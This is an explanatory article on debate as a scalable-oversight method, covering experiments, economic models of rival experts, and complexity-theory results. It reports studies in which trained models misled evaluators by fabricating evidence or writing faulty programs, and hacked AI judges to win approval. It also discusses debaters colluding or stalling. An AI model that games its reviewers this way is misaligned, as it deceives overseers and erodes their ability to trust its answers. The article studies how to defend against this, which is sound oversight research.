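# Can Debate Make AI Systems Answer Questions They Could Not Answer Unaided?

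## What debate is and what the claim about better answers means

In AI safety research, debate is a game in which two AI systems argue before a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, and earn rewards based on the verdict. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the game in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train systems on questions too hard for people to check directly. Debate is a form of scalable oversight, a family of methods that aim to let people supervise systems more capable than themselves. Proponents hope that competition between the systems will reward true answers even when the judge could not have settled the question alone, so that the systems learn to give better answers.

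Debate is meant to address a problem in ordinary training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a reviewer scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reviewer can be a person or another model. Using a model as the reviewer is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. Either way, the reward depends on what the reviewer can recognise. When the reviewer doesn't know enough to tell a right answer from a convincing wrong one, the two earn the same score, and the model may stop improving. If convincing wrong answers are easier to produce, training favours them.

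Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) observed this with human reviewers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, using rewards designed to imitate human approval. 45 evaluators checked the results, with three minutes for each passage question and ten for each program. Training raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the set-up, but barely changed how often the answers were correct. In one set-up, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. For instance, the trained models fabricated supporting evidence or wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests an evaluator would think of. Experts with unlimited time would have caught more of these problems, so the figures are a poor guide to expert review, but experts' knowledge is also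 limited.

AI reviewers have the same weakness. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school arithmetic against judges that saw each problem and solution but no answer key. Before training, one judge accepted 69% of a model's answers to new problems, and 61% were correct. After the model was trained, the judge accepted 90% of its answers, but only 59% were correct. The same training method raised that model's accuracy by about five points when Wang used the answer key as the reward, so the judge was the reason accuracy hadn't improved. In one accepted solution, about three people who drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, every step was right except the last, which gave the total as 31 instead of 41. Gaining a judge's approval through its errors is called judge hacking.

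Irving and colleagues arranged tasks by how much help a reviewer needs. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves. They can't demonstrate others, such as a backflip by an oddly built robot, but can recognise when they are done well. For harder tasks, an answer's flaws may be too subtle for the reviewer to find, so a system that points out flaws helps. But an alleged flaw can be spurious, so something must be able to answer the criticism, then answer the reply, and so on. In debate, two opposing systems exchange these criticisms and replies until the judge can decide.

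### One debate, from question to reward

In the 2018 version, debate is a zero-sum game. Both debaters see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge picks a winner.

The paper's example is a question about where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, proposes Alaska, and the other, Bob, proposes Bali. The judge leans towards Bob because Bali sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge does not have to compare every beach and climate, because the debaters follow a single line of argument through a very large tree of possible ones, and each has a reason to steer it towards the other's weakest point.

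All this depends on the paper's central claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that holds, a debater that opens with a false answer should expect to lose, so the best strategy is to tell the truth. The paper treats the claim as something to test in each setting, but it also shows that an idealised debate lets a limited judge settle far harder questions than the judge could check alone.

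Many recent experiments use an asymmetric form of debate, in which a proposer gives an answer and a critic assesses it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) uses one version for training. The proposer reads a mathematics problem, reasons in private and writes out a solution. The critic reads the problem and the solution and writes a short critique. The judge, a weaker model that stays fixed during training, then reads the problem, solution and critique and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The proposer's reward, r, is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic receives 1 − r. If six of the eight votes favour the proposer, it receives 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. One model plays both roles and learns from both, which keeps the two sides roughly matched. This arrangement, called self-play, earlier produced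 very strong programs for Go and chess. A longer version lets the proposer rebut the critique before the vote.

In the arithmetic example above, a judge working alone has to notice that 5, 8 and 28 do not add up to 31. A critic that is rewarded when the proposer loses has a reason to find and quote the faulty line, which leaves the judge one sum to check. But if the proposer had written the correct total, 41, the critic would still have received a higher reward for persuading the judge that something was wrong. Debate therefore needs a judge that can recognize bad objections as well as bad answers.

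Debate designs differ in how much freedom they give the debaters. Irving and colleagues wanted debaters to choose their own positions, so that the rules would not force anyone to lie. Many later experiments instead assign one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one. This guarantees a disagreement for the judge to resolve, but it also fixes how often the debaters defend the truth, so these experiments cannot show whether they would have given better answers. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the proposer write its own answer and the critic agree or disagree with it.

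The 2018 proposal presented debate as a training method. After training, the system can give its answer without a debate, although it might rehearse one privately to strengthen the answer. The overseer, meaning whoever must decide whether to rely on the answer, then sees no arguments and depends on the habits the system learned in training. Debate can also be staged between finished models over each new question. This doesn't change the models, so the proposer's opening answer is no better or worse than before. The overseer gets a transcript and a verdict on that answer, but several models must be run each time.

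Researchers often study debates of this second sort because training is expensive. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) did this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* and described their results as a proxy for debate's value in training. The proxy is imperfect because, as they pointed out, the theory predicts accurate supervision only after training against the judge is complete, and models that have never trained for debate may argue quite differently from models that have.

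### Three ways of being unable to answer

A system may be unable to answer a question unaided because the ability it needs is unreliable, latent or missing. Whether debate can help depends on which of these is the case.

A model with an unreliable ability may fail on a single attempt but succeed on some of many. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts is correct. If a model makes n attempts at a problem and c of them succeed, the standard estimate is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. A large gap between pass@1 and pass@64 means that the model can find the right answer but usually gives a wrong one. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that training enabled a small model to solve 29 arithmetic problems that it had previously got wrong when giving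 its single most likely answer. The untrained model had succeeded in 23.5% of single attempts at these problems and had solved every one within 64 attempts, so training had made existing solutions more frequent.

A latent ability is one that the model's training reward never drew out, or even suppressed. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, produced such a case by accident. They trained a model to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", using a strict AI judge to assign the reward. The judge rejected eleven of twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states. After training, on questions it had never trained on, the model refused to give 98% of the former-state capitals it had previously known. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of those it had refused. Judged only by its answers,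 the model would have seemed ignorant. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) makes the general point that a latent ability and an absent one can look the same from outside.

Experimenters count an ability as missing if a model doesn't show it within a set number of attempts. Without a limit, almost no ability would count as missing, since a model that picks its words at random will eventually write anything. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) describes an artificial task whose hardest problems leave too little room for the usual style of solution. The original model almost never solved them even with 1,024 attempts, but after reinforcement learning it reliably solved them within 16.

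Evidence from more natural tasks is weaker. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave a model 64 attempts at each of 100 questions that required two linked searches. Training made five questions newly solvable and one no longer solvable. They call such gains capability expansion, and distinguish them from efficiency improvement, which makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve. But on 100 mathematics problems, the same training made three newly solvable and three no longer solvable, so chance alone can produce changes nearly as large.

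*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) makes a similar distinction, between making accessible behaviour more likely and widening what a model can reach. Debate is easiest to use when the ability is unreliable or latent, because the right answer is already available and the reward only has to favour it. Yue and Vance describe the limit this way: "A reward can only choose among answers the student already gives." A missing ability can still emerge over a long training run, because each small change in the model alters which answers it gives next. But for debate to build one, the judge would have to recognise and reward early, partial successes. Zhai and colleagues avoided this difficulty by rewarding exact matches with known answers.

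### Better answers and better grounds for accepting them

The hope that debate leads to better answers involves two claims. The first is that proposer accuracy rises, meaning that the proposer gives correct answers more often. The second is that judge accuracy rises, meaning that more of the judge's verdicts are correct, so an overseer has reason to accept answers it would otherwise have had to set aside. Samuel Bowman, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, was making the second claim, about human judges, when he said in his 2023 talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* that debate seems to help humans answer questions they could not have answered otherwise.

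The judge's accuracy and the accuracy of the model's answers can each improve without the other. After a model has been trained, a debate about its answer may help the judge without changing the answer. During training, a proposer may improve while a critic learns to mislead the judge.

The overseer wants to know how likely an accepted answer is to be right, which depends on both the proposer and the judge. Suppose that 60% of the proposer's answers are right, and that the judge accepts 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. The fraction of all answers that are right and accepted is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, and the fraction that are wrong and accepted is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, so an accepted answer is right with probability 0.54/0.66, or about 82%. In terms of odds, the proposer's answers start at 3 to 2 in favour of being right, and acceptance multiplies those odds by 0.9/0.3 = 3.

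The table varies these assumptions.

| Proposer accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judge accuracy | Chance that an accepted answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 30% | 82% | 82% |
| 60% | 90% | 60% | 70% | 69% |
| 60% | 90% | 90% | 58% | 60% |
| 60% | 50% | 5% | 68% | 94% |
| 80% | 90% | 30% | 86% | 92% |
| 20% | 90% | 30% | 74% | 43% |

If the judge accepts wrong answers as often as right ones, an accepted answer is no more likely to be right than any other answer from the proposer, which is right 60% of the time. Judge hacking brings the two acceptance rates closer together. If the judge's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1%, as it did among the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study, while the proposer's accuracy stayed at 60% and the judge's acceptance of right answers at 90%, the chance that an accepted answer is right would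 fall from 77% to 67%.

Judge accuracy alone can mislead. The judge that accepts half of the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones gives the correct verdict only 68% of the time, yet 94% of the answers it accepts are right. However, it accepts just 32% of all answers. Bowman prefers this tradeoff and would let many debates end unresolved, provided that the resolved ones are correct. Elasky and colleagues add that, in training, rejecting a good answer only withholds a reward, while accepting a bad one reinforces flawed reasoning.

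The last row is the troubling one for hard questions. The judge is as discerning as in the first row, but the proposer is right only a fifth of the time, so an accepted answer is more likely to be wrong than right. An overseer who cannot check the answers does not know which row applies.

### What debate has to beat

A judge that reaches the right verdict after a debate might have reached it anyway, so experiments include direct answering, in which the judge answers the question with no help. If debate does no better, the arguments added nothing. When the debaters have a document that the judge lacks, Kenton and colleagues also let the judge answer with the whole document, which shows how much of its content the debate conveyed. How to interpret any gain depends on the judge's disadvantage. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Irving asked in what respect the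 debaters know more than the judge. Debaters who quote a text the judge cannot see provide a different kind of help from debaters who help the judge follow a proof.

Help from a single adviser may also be enough. In consultancy, one model argues for an answer and nobody opposes it, so any further gain from debate must come from the opposition. The comparison depends on how the consultant gets its answer. In their 2024 experiments, Kenton and colleagues assigned it the wrong answer half the time, to imitate a worst case in which people giving feedback cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. They conceded that this probably makes consultancy easy to beat. In open consultancy, the model chooses which answer to defend, which is closer to how people use AI systems and makes the comparison fairer. Elasky and colleagues show their judge the answer alone, then add its author's defence, then a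 critic's assessment, so that they can trace a gain to the element that produced it.

For training, the natural baseline is RLAIF without a critic, since it uses the same judge to reward the same proposer. Training on the known correct answers gives an approximate ceiling, and researchers can report how much of the gap between this baseline and the ceiling debate closes. A debate-trained model should also beat the untrained model when the latter gets many attempts and a vote among them, because repeated attempts can also improve results when a model answers correctly only some of the time. Another simple alternative is to have several models exchange answers and revise them, with no judge and no reward for winning. Papers often call this "multi-agent debate", but it tests whether models correct one another, not what a weaker judge could learn from their argument.

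Scoring any of these comparisons requires knowing the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues kept those answers out of their debate training and used them only for measurement, reasoning that anyone who had such answers for a real task would train on them directly. Researchers can therefore measure debate only on questions that they don't need it to answer, because they already have the answers.

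## Economic theory: when rivalry between experts rewards true answers

Suppose a person with no training in physics hires a physicist to answer questions and pays more for answers that look better. A quick, confident guess may look as good as the result of a week's calculation, so the physicist has little reason to calculate. The employer could hire a second physicist, who earns the fee by showing that the first answer is wrong. Whether the answers improve depends on what the second physicist objects to, how well the employer can follow the argument, and who gets the money when the employer can't decide.

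Mechanism design is the branch of economics that deals with choosing such rules. The designer assumes that the players will pursue their own interests, and looks for rules that lead them to produce the outcome the designer wants. Debate needs an adversarial form of mechanism design, in which the designer also assumes that the players will search for exploits. Training repeats the game many times and reinforces whatever wins, so it is likely to turn up loopholes that a human expert might overlook or be ashamed to use.

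### How much more a true answer earns

A simple invented example shows what the incentive to answer truthfully depends on. A proposer gives an answer, and a critic always objects to it. If the answer is wrong, the critic finds the real flaw with probability d. If the critic misses the flaw, or the answer is right, it raises a spurious objection. The judge upholds a real objection with probability u and a spurious one with probability f. The proposer earns 1 if the judge rejects the objection and 0 otherwise.

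A right answer has no real flaw, so the proposer loses only when the judge upholds a spurious objection, which happens with probability f. The proposer therefore earns 1 − f on average. If the answer is wrong, the critic finds a real flaw with probability d, and the judge upholds that objection with probability u. Otherwise the critic raises a spurious objection, so a wrong answer earns 1 − [du + (1 − d)f] on average. A right answer earns d(u − f) more than a wrong one, which is positive only if the critic sometimes finds real flaws and the judge upholds real objections more often than spurious ones.

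With d = 0.6, u = 0.8 and f = 0.3, a right answer earns 0.70 and a wrong one earns 1 − (0.48 + 0.12) = 0.40, so the right answer has an advantage of 0.30. If a judge instead reads the answers with no critic and accepts 90% of the right ones and 75% of the wrong ones, the advantage is 0.15. The critic therefore doubles the incentive to answer correctly, although the judge accepts fewer right answers.

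The next table keeps d and u fixed and lets the critic become better at making spurious objections sound convincing, so that f rises.

| Spurious objections upheld (f) | Reward for a right answer | Reward for a wrong answer | Advantage of the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.16 | −0.06 |

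At f = 0.8, the judge can't tell the two kinds of objection apart, so the proposer has no incentive to give right answers. Above 0.8, wrong answers get more reward, which could happen if real flaws are technical and spurious ones are easy to grasp. At f = 0.7, the judge rejects 70% of right answers, but they still get slightly more reward on average than wrong ones. Training responds to differences in reward, so it could still push the proposer towards right answers, but an overseer who relied on the verdicts would reject most of them.

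A small advantage may disappear if right answers take more work to produce. Suppose that careful work reduces the proposer's reward by c and raises its chance of being right by g. The work is worthwhile only if g × d(u − f) is greater than c. With c = 0.1 and the original f of 0.3, care that raises the chance of being right by 0.5 adds 0.15 to the expected reward, so it is worthwhile. On a harder question where care raises the chance by 0.2, it adds only 0.06, and the proposer does better to guess. AI models don't get tired, but careful work can still reduce their reward if a designer penalises long answers or limits reasoning time. Hard questions therefore weaken the incentive to work carefully even if the critic and the judge perform as well as they do on easier ones, which they probably don't.

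Training also changes d, u and f. It rewards a proposer for errors that are hard to find, which lowers d, and it rewards a critic for any objection that succeeds, which can raise both d and f. A designer who measures f = 0.3 before training therefore knows little about its value afterwards.

### What economists have proved about rival experts

Economists have long asked when a judge can rely on experts who want a particular verdict. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied experts whose evidence the judge can verify, so that they can withhold evidence but can't fake it. A single expert may then be enough if the judge is well informed and suspicious. For example, a used-car buyer who knows that the seller has the service record can take silence about it as a sign that it is bad. A naive buyer doesn't draw that conclusion, and Milgrom and Roberts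 found that competition among experts doesn't generally make up for naivety. It can if the experts' interests conflict sharply enough, because there is then always an expert who wants to show what another wants to hide. This result is the closest to the hope behind debate, because rivalry between the experts compensates for the judge's lack of knowledge.

Evidence also takes work to find. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) considered an employer who can't see how hard an investigator works and can pay only according to the final decision, much as debate rewards debaters only according to the verdict. A neutral investigator who searches on both sides may find evidence for each that cancels out, leaving the decision unchanged and the work unrewarded. An advocate for one side gains from each piece of evidence that helps that side. Dewatripont and Tirole concluded that two opposed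 advocates either produce more information than one neutral investigator or cost the employer less.

Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compared an arbitrator who hears two opposing parties with one who investigates alone. Hearing the parties was strictly better, even when the lone arbitrator was on average as well informed as they were. Shin attributed this advantage to the burden of proof, which determines who loses when neither side proves its case. When a party would almost certainly have proof if its claim were true, its failure to produce any counts against it, so the arbitrator can learn something even when neither side offers proof. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, made different assumptions and found that neither procedure was better in all cases. In their model, each party presents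 its most favourable evidence and the court decides by the difference between the two extremes, while a neutral investigator averages all the evidence.

In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) treated the judge's decision rule as part of the debate's design. In their model, five facts each favour one of two decisions, and the right decision is the one that most of the facts favour. The debaters know all five facts and can't lie, but the judge has time to hear only two. If a single speaker wins by naming any two facts in its favour, the judge errs in ten of the 32 possible combinations of facts, because the other three facts may all point the other way. Requiring both facts to come from the first three on the list, or both from the last two, cuts the errors to four. A speaker with three facts in its favour can always meet this requirement, but a speaker with only two usually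 can't.

Adding an opponent reduces errors only if the debaters speak in turn. If they each name one fact at the same time, the best possible rule produces the equivalent of five errors, compared with four for a single speaker. If one debater speaks and the other replies, the best rule produces three. Under that rule, only certain facts defeat a given opening fact, even though all five carry equal weight. If the second debater names none of them, the judge can infer that they favour the first. Most of the improvement came from a better rule for hearing one speaker, which cut the errors from ten to four, while the opponent's reply removed only one more. A fair test of debate should therefore compare it with consultancy before an equally careful judge.

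Competition can even reduce what the judge learns. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) gives the example of two drug companies, each of which can publish or withhold a complete test of its own drug. Each drug has a 20% chance of being highly effective for a given customer. Half of the customers always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to be highly effective for them. If neither company publishes, each sells to 25% of the customers, and if both publish, each sells to 34%. But a company that publishes alone sells to 20% while its rival sells to 40%, because every bad result sends customers to the untested drug. Each company therefore sells more by withholding its test, whatever the other does, so neither publishes. If the two companies had colluded to maximise their joint sales, they would have published both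 tests.

The outcome changes if each company can also test its rival's drug, since each then wants to expose the other. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove more generally that, whatever the players want, competition gives the judge at least as much information as collusion would, provided that each player alone could reveal as much as all of them together. A debate meets this condition only if the critic can expose flaws in the proposer's answer, so a format in which each debater may only praise its own answer fails it.

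Gentzkow and Kamenica show that players with exactly opposed interests reveal everything if each can run any test it likes and their rewards depend on the judge's beliefs in a sufficiently nonlinear way. Suppose instead that the reward is linear, so that a debater receives simply the probability the judge gives to its answer. A debater that doesn't know in advance what a test will show then gains nothing by running it, because a good result would raise the reward, a bad one would lower it, and for a rational judge these changes average out to zero. This problem doesn't arise for a debater that already knows the result. Rewards based on the share of a judge's votes are close to linear, so they may give debaters little reason to investigate what they don't yet know.

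In a laboratory experiment with human subjects, *Competition in Persuasion* (Wu and Ye, 2021) found that two competing persuaders who disclosed information in turn revealed more in total than a single persuader. But Gentzkow and Kamenica cite a proof that adding a persuader can reduce the information revealed when persuaders move one after another.

### Where AI debaters depart from these models

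Most of these results assume that experts can't invent evidence, but language models can, and did in the experiments by Wen and colleagues. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, defend the assumption for simple claims, arguing that a debater gains nothing by lying if the opponent can point out the lie and the judge can check and penalise it. This argument covers a quotation that the judge can look up, but not a claim that a long proof has no gaps.

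The assumption of opposed interests is easier to satisfy, because the designer sets the rewards. But opposed rewards don't give the debaters separate knowledge. Gentzkow and Kamenica point out that the two advocates in Shin's model each get an independent look at the evidence, while the investigator gets only one. In self-play, both debaters are the same AI model, so the critic is likely to miss any mistake the proposer makes because of a gap in the model's knowledge, however large the reward for finding it.

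The assumption that fails most plainly is that the judge is rational. Gentzkow and Kamenica's judge updates its beliefs perfectly and can process any amount of information without effort, so no player can obscure what another reveals, and the worst a player can do is add nothing. A person or a small model reading a transcript may well miss one good objection among twenty bad ones. In the illustration, this clutter lowers u, and it also raises f if the judge accepts some of the bad objections.

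The theorems also describe play at equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing its strategy alone. Training may never reach an equilibrium. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies how players could find one when their moves are sentences. A message of n bits allows 2ⁿ moves, far too many to compare one by one. The paper measures a player's performance by its regret, the gap between the reward it earned over many rounds and the reward its best single move would have earned. In a zero-sum game, if both players' average regret shrinks to zero, their average play approaches an equilibrium.

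Earlier work had shown that this can take impossibly long even for a player with a perfect tool for finding the best reply to everything the opponent has done so far. Adding random noise to the tool's calculation solves the problem, because regret then grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. Chen and colleagues extended the result to a stricter kind of regret and found that adding noise to debates between language models improved the outcome in some settings. But a trained model is at best a rough substitute for the perfect tool, so the guarantee doesn't cover ordinary debate training.

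### When the judge runs out of patience

Kovařík and Carey modelled debate with a judge who reasons well but can take in only a limited amount of information. The world is a list of features, each a number between 0 and 1, and the correct answer to the question is a quantity that depends on some of them. Both debaters see every feature and state their answers at the same time. They then take turns revealing one feature each for N rounds, so the judge sees 2N features. The judge updates its estimate correctly on each one, except that it ignores the debaters' reasons for choosing what to show. If the final estimate is e and the answers are a₁ and a₂, the first debater's payoff is |e − a₂| − |e − a₁|, and the second debater's payoff is the negative of that. Each debater therefore does better when the estimate is close to its own answer and far from its opponent's. Kovařík and Carey call a debate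 truth-promoting if optimal play always leads to the right answer.

If the answer depends on at most N features, the true answer wins, because either debater can reveal all of them in its own turns, whatever the other does. One more feature can be enough to make debate fail. Kovařík and Carey construct questions depending on N + 1 features for which the worst-case error is as large as possible, and others for which the average error is half that maximum.

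A three-round debate can reach the wrong verdict about a machine that works only if four parts are all sound, when the judge presumes that any unseen part is faulty. Even if the machine works, the honest debater can show only three sound parts while the opponent talks about something irrelevant, so the judge decides that the machine is broken. Other questions are unstable. If the answer depends on whether the number of defects is odd or even, each newly revealed defect can reverse the judge's opinion, and the verdict depends on when the debate stops. A dishonest debater can also stall by raising an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely solution. The honest debater must use a turn to present the solution, or several turns if it has several parts, and may run out of turns before making its own case.

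Debate does better when the arguments are independent pieces of evidence, as the pros and cons of buying a car roughly are. Each argument then shifts the judge's log-odds by a fixed amount, each debater's best strategy is to use its strongest arguments, and the order of speaking makes no difference. The remaining error comes from the arguments that nobody had time to make, so a short debate works against a side whose case rests on many small points. Suppose the odds start even and each unit of evidence doubles them. One side has arguments worth 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1 units, and the other has arguments worth 3 and 2. After two rounds, each side has presented 5 units, and the judge gives each a 50% chance of being right. After five rounds, the first side leads by 8 units to 5, so the odds are 8 to 1 in its favor, or 89%.

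Unlike the debaters in this model, real debaters can make general claims. Kovařík and Carey describe a judge who may inspect only one pixel of a picture that shows either a dog or a cat. One debater says that a brown patch in the middle is the dog's ear, and the other says that it is a collar on a white cat. Each claim commits the debater to further ones, until the two disagree about the colour of a particular pixel, which the judge then inspects. In this way a debate can settle a question that depends on far more features than the judge could read. Kovařík and Carey regard such commitments as critical to debate's success, but their theorems don't cover them.

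### Measuring the reward for telling the truth

The economic models above concern what a debater earns by telling the truth, whereas most experiments measure how often the judge is right. A judge can often be right even when the debater has no incentive to be truthful. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, imagine a procedure in which the judge believes whatever the model says. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model released in 2024, choose which answer to defend, it chose the right one more than 90% of the time. The trusting judge would therefore be right just as often, even though the model would have earned as much by lying.

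One proposed alternative is the agent score difference. Researchers run the procedure twice, with the agent arguing for the right answer in one run and the wrong answer in the other, and record the probability that the judge gives to the agent's answer each time. The agent score difference is log p(right) − log p(wrong). If the judge believes a truthful agent with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. The two probabilities needn't add up to 1, because they come from separate runs. A judge who always believes the agent gives its answer probability 1 in both runs, so the difference is zero.

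Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 grade-school arithmetic problems, each paired with a plausible wrong answer. The judge was GPT-4o mini, and the agents were stronger models, some of which had a calculator. The reported scores use squared errors instead of logarithms, which gives a scale from −2 to 2.

| Procedure | Average agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 |
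| Direct answering | 1.24 |
| Consultancy, one argument | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, judge asks questions (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Debate scored highest, but by a modest margin. The score for direct answering corresponds to a judge that gives the right answer an average probability of about 81%, and the scores for debate with simultaneous arguments correspond to about 85%. The judge could already solve most of the problems, so it had little to gain. Consultancy did surprisingly badly when the judge could question the consultant. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues infer that the exchange made the judge easier to manipulate.

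To connect these scores with behaviour, they assume that an agent argues for the right answer with probability e^(D/β)/(1 + e^(D/β)), where D is the score difference and β measures how weakly the agent responds to reward. With β = 1, the average scores would produce truthful arguments about 80% of the time under debate, 77% under consultancy with one argument, and 57% to 59% when the judge asks questions. Nobody knows the right β for a model in training, and the agents in the experiment lied because a prompt told them to, not in response to rewards. An average can also hide rare but serious failures, so Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest reporting the worst differences as well.

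### Choosing the rules

A designer has to decide whether debaters choose their own answers. Assigning sides gives a model practice at defending wrong answers and rewards it when it succeeds. If both debaters choose freely and true answers are rewarded, both should give the same right answer. They then have nothing to argue about, and the judge can't tell them apart from two debaters who share a mistake. If the proposer chooses an answer and the critic looks for faults in it, the two still compete, and the incentive d(u − f) applies to the answer itself.

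Irving and colleagues chose a zero-sum reward, which stops the debaters from both gaining by colluding against the judge. Kovařík and Carey warn that other rewards can give both debaters a reason to stay silent, for instance if both earn a bonus whenever both answers look good. But a zero-sum reward also gives a critic no reason to concede that an answer is right, and spurious critiques do appear in training.

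The order of speaking matters because the last speaker can make bold claims that nobody will answer. Randomizing the order is fair to the debaters but doesn't make the verdict more accurate. Kovařík and Carey suggest checking how much the result changes when the order is reversed. If the judge's estimate ends at 0.3 with one order and 0.7 with the other, at least one of the two must be off by 0.2 or more. An overseer can run this check without knowing the answer, but it misses some failures, as in the example of the four-part machine, where both orders lead to the same wrong verdict. On the arithmetic problems, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found no significant difference between simultaneous and sequential debate, or between two turns and four, possibly because the problems were so simple.

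When a debate consists of one answer and one critique, the critic speaks last. Letting the proposer reply should help it defeat spurious objections, which lowers f, but the proposer can also use a clever reply to talk the judge out of a real objection, which lowers u. For a given d, the reply strengthens the incentive only if f falls by more than u does. The same condition applies to placing the burden of proof on the critic, so that the proposer wins whenever the judge is unsure. Researchers have tried such rules on human debaters.

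Penalizing failed objections can discourage critics from raising spurious ones. In the illustration, suppose the critic earns 1 if the judge upholds its objection, loses k if the judge rejects it, and earns nothing by staying silent. A spurious objection then earns f − (1 − f)k on average. With f = 0.3, silence is better once k exceeds about 0.43. A real objection earns u − (1 − u)k on average, which with u = 0.8 stays positive until k reaches 4. A penalty of 1 therefore removes the spurious objections and keeps the real ones. If the judge accepts every unopposed answer, the proposer now earns 1 for a right answer and an average of 1 − du = 0.52 for a wrong one, so the advantage of answering truthfully rises from 0.30 to 0.48. However, the rewards are no longer zero-sum, so collusion is again a danger. Giving the penalty to the proposer makes them zero-sum again but reduces the advantage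 to 0.36, because a proposer with a wrong answer sometimes receives the penalty.

The scheme relies on a critic that knows which of its objections are spurious and a judge that can still distinguish them from real ones. If f rises to 0.7, only penalties between about 2.3 and 4 work. At f = 0.8, no penalty works, because any penalty large enough to deter spurious objections also deters real ones.

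## Complexity theory: what a limited judge can decide with two strong debaters

In the example of the dog and the cat, two debaters settled what a whole picture showed by having the judge inspect one pixel. Theorists use complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, to work out how far this method extends. They replace the human judge with a program that never makes a mistake but has little time, and ask which questions it can settle when two much stronger debaters argue in front of it.

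### P, NP and PSPACE

A program runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, the length of the question. For a question of 100 symbols, n³ is a million steps, which a computer doing a billion steps a second finishes in a millisecond. The same computer would need about 40 trillion years for 2ⁿ steps, which is about 10³⁰. Theorists therefore use polynomial time as a rough definition of what is feasible.

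P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a program can answer in polynomial time, such as whether a given number is prime. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof, called a witness, that a program can check in polynomial time. For example, it may be very hard to find out whether some route through 60 towns is shorter than 1,000 kilometres, but anyone who is given such a route can check it by adding up the distances.

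PSPACE is the class of questions that a program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. A program can play through every possible game, one at a time, while storing only the current one. P lies inside NP, which lies inside PSPACE. Most researchers believe that the three classes differ, although nobody has proved that P and NP do.

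### What each turn of a debate adds

Irving and colleagues represent the judge as a polynomial-time program, H, that reads a text and outputs "true" or "false". If H sees only the question, q, it can settle the questions in P. Suppose a model, Alice, adds a message x, such as a route through the towns. The answer is "yes" if some message makes H output "true", written ∃x H(q, x). Questions of this form make up NP. Irving and colleagues compare this case to ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a model may find a solution that its reviewer couldn't have found but must be able to recognise.

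Some questions have no obvious witness. Suppose the question is whether the shortest route goes straight from Leeds to York. Alice can present a route that does, but the judge can't tell whether a shorter one exists. A second model, Bob, can reply with any shorter route he knows. If Alice's route is the shortest, Bob can't give one, so the judge can settle statements of the form "there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) is true". Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every".

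| What the judge reads | Statement the judge can settle | Class |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | H(q) | P |
| One message from Alice | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| A message from Alice and a reply from Bob | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| A fixed number of turns, n | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) | ΣₙP |
| A number of turns that grows polynomially with the question | The same, with more turns for longer questions | PSPACE |

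The last row is the 2018 theorem. For any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate with polynomially many turns leads to the right answer. Irving and colleagues prove this using the textbook result that every PSPACE problem can be written as such an alternating statement.

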